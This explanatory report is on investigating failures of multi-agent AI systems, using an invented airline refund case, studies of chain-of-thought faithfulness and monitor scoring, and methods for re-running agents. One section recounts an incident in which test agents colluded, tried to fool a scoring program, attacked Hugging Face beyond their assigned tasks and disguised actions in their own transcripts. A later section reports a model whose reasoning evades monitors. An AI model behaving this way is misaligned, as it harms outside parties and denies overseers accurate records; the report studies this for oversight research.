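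| Zhu and Pu, planted faults | Reduced to generic fields | 9.7% to 11.1% | At most 0.5% |
| Zhu and Pu, 218 of the TraceElephant failures | Fuller version | 16.1% to 41.7% | 9.6% to 24.3% |
| Zhu and Pu, 218 of the TraceElephant failures | Contents removed | 0% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Without agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Chen and colleagues | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
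| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |

Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Zhu and Pu used newer models on the TraceElephant failures than Chen and colleagues did but got lower scores, perhaps because they cut the middle out of long inputs. Chen and colleagues' main results also come from tests in which the model was given the correct answer to the failed task, which an evaluator investigating a real failure may not have. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26.1%.

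### Where the refund went wrong

People also disagree about the decisive step. When Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Some of this disagreement may come from the question itself, because "where the error began" and "where it showed" can be different steps. The refund run has several defensible answers:

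| Meaning of "the step that went wrong" | Step | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The fault entered the run | e2: the memory search had no customer filter | Limit searches to the customer's own cases |
| The fault first became visible | e3: another customer's note entered the workspace | Check who owns a note before copying it |
| A check that should have caught the fault didn't | e8, if the coordinator had to confirm approval | Block large payments without an approval |
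| The damage appeared | e8: the airline paid 180 euros | Try to recover the money |

Zhu and Pu look for the step where the fault entered. Chen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. If a later component is meant to catch the mistake, the failure isn't inevitable until that component misses it.

This definition gives an odd result if no component had to check for approval. Under the airline's scoring rule, the refund was certain to win once the last proposal arrived at e6 with a score of only 0.41. Taken literally, the definition makes e6 the decisive step, so the blame falls on the agent that proposed asking a human, although that was the safest proposal in the run. If the coordinator had to confirm the approval, the decisive step is e8, which makes much more sense.

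A model that answers e8 scores zero if the annotator chose e2, even though each answer identifies a real weakness. The airline needs both repairs, so evaluators should record where the fault entered and the last point where the ensemble could have stopped it.

An evaluator can't use either definition to identify a fault in an earlier run. Note m17 came from case C-118, and the memory store may have saved it without recording which customer it applied to. An evaluator who has to choose one of the nine events can't name that omission as the fault.

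### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

Outsiders have already had to investigate, on a large scale, an ensemble that nobody had designed as one. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on it at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their scope as 7 to 13 July. The investigators say that OpenAI's scope began on 26 June but that nearly all the transcripts they reviewed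 dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators had two main sources: a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and unedited reasoning from one agent's run. They received this material in stages. After the first visit, they had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. After the second, they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts. Outside investigators who accept the first logs they receive may never learn what is missing from them.

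The investigators couldn't have read everything themselves. At ten seconds per item, 70,000 messages and files would take about 194 hours, but three people working eight-hour days for six days have only 144 hours between them. The transcripts were far longer. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about \$400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI.

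An automated classifier sorted the messages by purpose. It was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged those two categories. This made the results less detailed but more trustworthy.

They also randomly sampled 30 agents' runs to see how far one coordinating agent's influence reached. Nine of the 30 agents (30%) had received tasks from it, directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

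METR concludes that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to fool the scoring program. The attack grew out of these projects. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked rather than to steal answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

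The data didn't capture all of the agents' communication, which also took place on smaller message boards. The investigators had to reconstruct the message times, so these may contain small errors. They also couldn't explain why the runs of many agents, including large parts of two groups that had started at different times, ended early on 12 July. Recording a termination criterion for each run might have made the reason clear.

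In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agent had successfully disguised some of its actions, so the transcript wasn't an accurate record of what it had done. All the cases they found were small, but successful disguises are hard to detect, so the true share may be higher. Investigators in a similar case would want records that the agents couldn't influence.

Even an accurate log can be misread. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. An evaluator with only the logs and nobody to ask could easily build a whole timeline on such a mistake.

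The analysis covered only agents that had used the message board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most never used the board. The data can therefore show how the participants behaved, but the investigators would need comparable transcripts from the other agents to find out how the participants differed from them.

The agreement with OpenAI allowed the company to remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. It acknowledges that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident,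 including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, gives a longer timeline. Agents had already left one another messages during training in May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage and a further investigation in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its tests on 7 July.

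The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until 19 July. OpenAI reported that in early July its incident response leaders hadn't recognised the message board or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had records of the earlier activity, but nobody had connected them in time. METR didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or see OpenAI's report before publication, so this explanation of the delay comes from OpenAI alone.

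## Testing why the ensemble acted: recorded reasoning and re-runs

The log of the invented refund run shows that m17, the note about another customer's approval, entered the workspace at e3 and that the ensemble chose the refund at e7. This order doesn't show that m17 caused the choice. The earlier calculation, in which the voucher wins once m17's bonus is removed, assumes that the agents would have made the same proposals without m17, and nobody can check that from the log alone.

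The investigator can also check whether the agents wrote down their reasoning before they acted, and may be able to run the ensemble again without m17.

### How much reasoning reaches the log

Many models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can save all of this text. A company that sells access to a closed model may return the full text, a summary or nothing. METR, for example, needed a special arrangement with OpenAI to read GPT-5's reasoning.

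The log should record which of these the airline received. An empty field could mean that the provider withheld the text or that the model wrote none. A summary needs its own label, because the summarizer might have dropped the only clause that mentioned m17.

### Whether the text names what drove the answer

Reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects what drove the answer. The usual test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a hint that a Stanford professor favours that option. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

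*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. When this happened, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in its reasoning least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. In an earlier study that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

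These rates depend partly on the method of classification. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. m17 would probably look like a helpful hint to an agent handling a refund.

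*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option, and its written reasoning might then give the argument that led to its answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect. I think the objection weakens the hint test as a measure of honesty, but our investigator still can't conclude that m17 had no effect just because the agent didn't mention it.

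Emmons and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that these failures occur mainly on easy questions. If a model can answer without reasoning, its written reasoning may be a justification added afterwards, but a model that needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer should reveal more in it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hard prediction tasks. In one task, a model chose between ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers sampled at least 1,000 answers per case with a fact in the prompt and as many without it. They kept cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly when it couldn't reason first.

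The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. The main results come from Qwen3-8B, and the largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the models an airline would use. Bürger and colleagues still expect the reasoning to be reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the factor. A model probably needs far fewer steps to take a one-line approval note into account.

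### Text that steers an action

Unfaithful reasoning can still affect what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether agents would move a file that was locked in one version of a task and unlocked in the other. With their own reasoning, the agents never moved the locked file. When given reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

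*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar swap of reasoning between unrelated decisions. In 396 mismatched pairs, the agent gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that belonged to the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that belonged to the prompt.

Bürger and colleagues connect the two findings by taking reasoning a model had written without one of the facts and adding the fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the usual effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of each fact's influence had passed through reasoning that didn't mention it. In the refund run, m17 might similarly lead an agent to write "this customer qualifies for a refund", and that sentence might lead to the payment.

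An investigator can also test the reason the agent gave. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor the agent called decisive in its reasoning and checks whether the behaviour changes too. If the coordinator wrote that it was paying because the flight was cancelled, the airline could change the record to show that the flight departed. If the ensemble still pays, the stated reason wasn't the decisive one.

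### OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness. An agent is monitorable if a person or another model can work out something specific about its behaviour from the available text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task and a monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure defined in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026). The measure multiplies the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears.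 A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most text lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In two of the test environments, the gap remained even when the texts were equally long. In those environments, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent rationale.

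OpenAI cautions that its concerns rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The results above come from tests without such instructions, so that caution doesn't apply to them. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. It found that Astra can shape its reasoning on request, for example by alternating upper and lower case. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such requests 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

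The cause of the greater control is still unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and quite confident that Astra's architecture isn't the cause. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending its looped design until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

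### Why the airline should still keep the text

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than monitors limited to actions. The difference matters most when an honest mistake and a deliberate one would produce the same actions. Kirgis and colleagues note that intentions often appear in the reasoning before any action reflects them. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) says the reasoning can be useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer.

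The airline should keep the final answers too, because neither text reliably includes what the other leaves out. A keyword search of Young's runs found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Astra showed the opposite pattern in one of OpenAI's health tests. Its reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, but its answers cited the added information more often.

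If the coordinator wrote "a supervisor has approved this", the investigator would have good reason to test m17 first. If it wrote only about the airline's cancellation policy, m17 would still be a possible cause.

### Reasons written after the event

Some models act without writing any reasoning. Asking them to explain themselves as they work can change what they do, so Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, reconstruct possible reasons afterwards:

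1. A second agent, with the same model and settings as the first, receives the original prompt and the original output. It writes several lines of reasoning that could connect them.
2. If the model can't fill in text between a fixed beginning and end, the second agent reasons from the prompt alone, and Watson discards every attempt that reaches a different output.
3. Watson hides one part of the prompt at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the original output shift.
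4. A judge model rejects any reasoning that neglects the influential parts or dwells on the unimportant ones. Watson then summarises the rest.

The third step is the most valuable for the refund, because if hiding m17 makes "issue the refund" much less likely, that is evidence about the model's behaviour. The written reasoning is only a hypothesis, because several lines of reasoning could lead from the same prompt to the same output, and the filter keeps those that sound right to a judge.

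The log should therefore keep reconstructed reasons in a separate field, and record which model wrote them, when and by what method. If a customer asks the coordinator a day later why it paid, its reply belongs in that field too, because the coordinator wrote it after the payment, even if the same model made the decision.

### What a re-run requires

A re-run can test such a hypothesis, but only if the airline saved enough to restore the situation:

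| What to store | In the refund run | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated version behind each agent | A newer model may behave differently |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit, any seed | The re-run may be more or less random than the original |
| Prompts | The full text each agent received, including tool descriptions | The agents answer a different question |
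| Tool results | The items returned at e2 and the receipt at e8 | The tools may return something new |
| Workspace and memory | Version 1 of the workspace; m17 as it then stood | The run starts from the wrong state |
| Scaffold version | The scoring rule and the tie-break | The same proposals may lead to another choice |

An ordinary transcript doesn't contain all this. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to re-run failures from two public collections but found that logs of agent messages alone weren't enough. They had to produce new failures with a system that saved its state at every step.

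Even with identical settings, a re-run may not reproduce the output. Models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but small differences in arithmetic remain. Computers round decimal numbers, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit. A provider that processes many customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order each time, and when two tokens are almost tied, the resulting difference can change which one the model picks. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in 1,000 tokens would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and everything after the first change might differ as well.

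### Playback and re-runs with one change

Playback feeds the recorded model answers and tool results back through the scaffold without calling a model or a tool. If the scaffold is deterministic, playback gives the same result every time, so an auditor can use it to confirm that the scoring rule selected the refund. It can't show what an agent would have written without m17, because it uses only the recorded answers.

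To test why the ensemble acted, the investigator has to restore a saved state, change one thing and let the models run from there. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for agents that search for documents. It reuses the log up to a search, deletes one of the ten documents returned and lets the agent continue. The paper attributes every later difference to the deleted document. That follows only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its original steps exactly, so the investigator also needs re-runs with nothing deleted.

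*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step instead of removing information. It re-runs everything after the replacement and looks for steps where a different action turns a failure into a success.

### DoVer

DoVer applies the same idea to multi-agent systems. The log-reading methods described earlier stop once they have named a suspect step, while DoVer treats the suspect as a hypothesis and tests it:

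1. A model divides the failed run into trials, each consisting of a plan and the attempt to carry it out.
2. For each trial, it names a suspect step and agent, with a reason.
3. It writes a correction, either to the plan or to the coordinating agent's instructions.
4. The system restores the state just before that step, inserts the correction and continues. It does this three times.

The hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs, but fewer than two runs succeed and progress rises by no more than 20%. If progress rises by more than 20%, it counts as partly validated. Any other result is inconclusive.

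| Tasks | Trials tested | Successful runs | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

With a different agent framework, 49% of runs on a set of mathematics problems succeeded after the correction. Two simpler methods, which had a model criticise and revise the final answer, repaired none of the 26 failures in the mixed GAIA set.

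The refuted hypotheses show that reading a log can lead to the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the model attributed the failure to a web agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened it. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, the agent did, and the task still failed. Many other results were inconclusive because the agents lacked the capabilities to carry out the correction. For example, one correction told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for that. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

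Two successes in three runs are weak grounds for the label "validated." If a trial had failed partly through bad luck and would succeed 30% of the time without any correction, at least two of three runs would succeed about 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). A good correction can also compensate for a fault that began elsewhere. DoVer's results are therefore stronger evidence that a repair works than that the suspect step caused the failure.

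### Running the refund 20 times with m17 and 20 times without

Suppose the airline restores the refund run to the moment before the memory search returns its results. It replaces the refund tool with a simulated one, so that no money moves. In 20 runs, the search returns m17 as before, and in the other 20 it returns nothing. The airline alternates between the two, so that any change at the model provider affects both groups. The invented results are:

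| | Runs | Refunds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With m17 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Without m17 | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The difference is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, or 55 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25/20 + 0.20 × 0.80/20) ≈ 0.13,

which gives a 95% interval of 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.13, or about 29 to 81 points. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives about 24 to 73 points. Both intervals are wide, but both are well above zero. The investigator can conclude that m17 made a refund considerably more likely in this situation, with these models and this scaffold.

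We can infer less from this result about the payment that actually happened. The measure that Bürger and colleagues use for medical answers gives (0.75 − 0.20)/0.75, or about 73%. This means m17 influenced at least 73% of the refunds in the first group, if we assume that the ensemble reaches a refund on other grounds no more often with the note than without it. But Bürger and colleagues stress that such an experiment can't identify which individual answers belong to that share, so the payment at e8 could be one of the refunds the ensemble would have made anyway.

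The 40 runs also don't show which feature of m17 mattered. Perhaps any note about refunds would have had the same effect. The airline could add a third group in which the search returns an unrelated note, and a fourth in which m17 names its owner in the sentence itself. That wording nearly eliminated the misuse of logins in So and colleagues' experiment.

The four refunds without m17 give the airline another reason to have the refund tool block unapproved large payments, whatever is in the workspace.

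One run with m17 and one without it would have been a poor test. If the true refund rates are 75% with m17 and 20% without it, the pair would show a refund with m17 and none without it only 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.80). Smaller effects need far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20%, the airline would need about 290 runs in each group.

### When nobody can run it again

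The airline can't take back the 180-euro refund to re-run the ensemble's decision. A simulated refund tool lets the ensemble decide again, but it can't reproduce anything that depended on the real payment, such as the customer's next message. The simulation also has to be convincing, because an agent that notices it is in a test may behave differently.

Outside services change too. A fare database or a web page may return something new next month, and the memory store may have merged or deleted m17. The investigator can use recorded results in place of these services until the changed run makes a request that the original run didn't. Without m17, an agent might search for the customer's flight history, and the log would contain no result for that search. The investigator then has to invent a result or end the run there, and should record which.

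Once a provider withdraws the model version behind the coordinator, a re-run with its successor provides evidence only about the successor. The airline can avoid this by using open-weight models and keeping copies. Otherwise, it should run its tests soon after an incident and ask the provider for advance notice of withdrawals.

Some systems don't support re-runs. DoVer needs a framework that can save and restore its state, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues say that adding this took considerable engineering work even in the two frameworks they used. They didn't test systems whose agents work at the same time without waiting for one another. If the airline's ensemble works that way, the investigator may have to compare past runs with and without a stray note instead.
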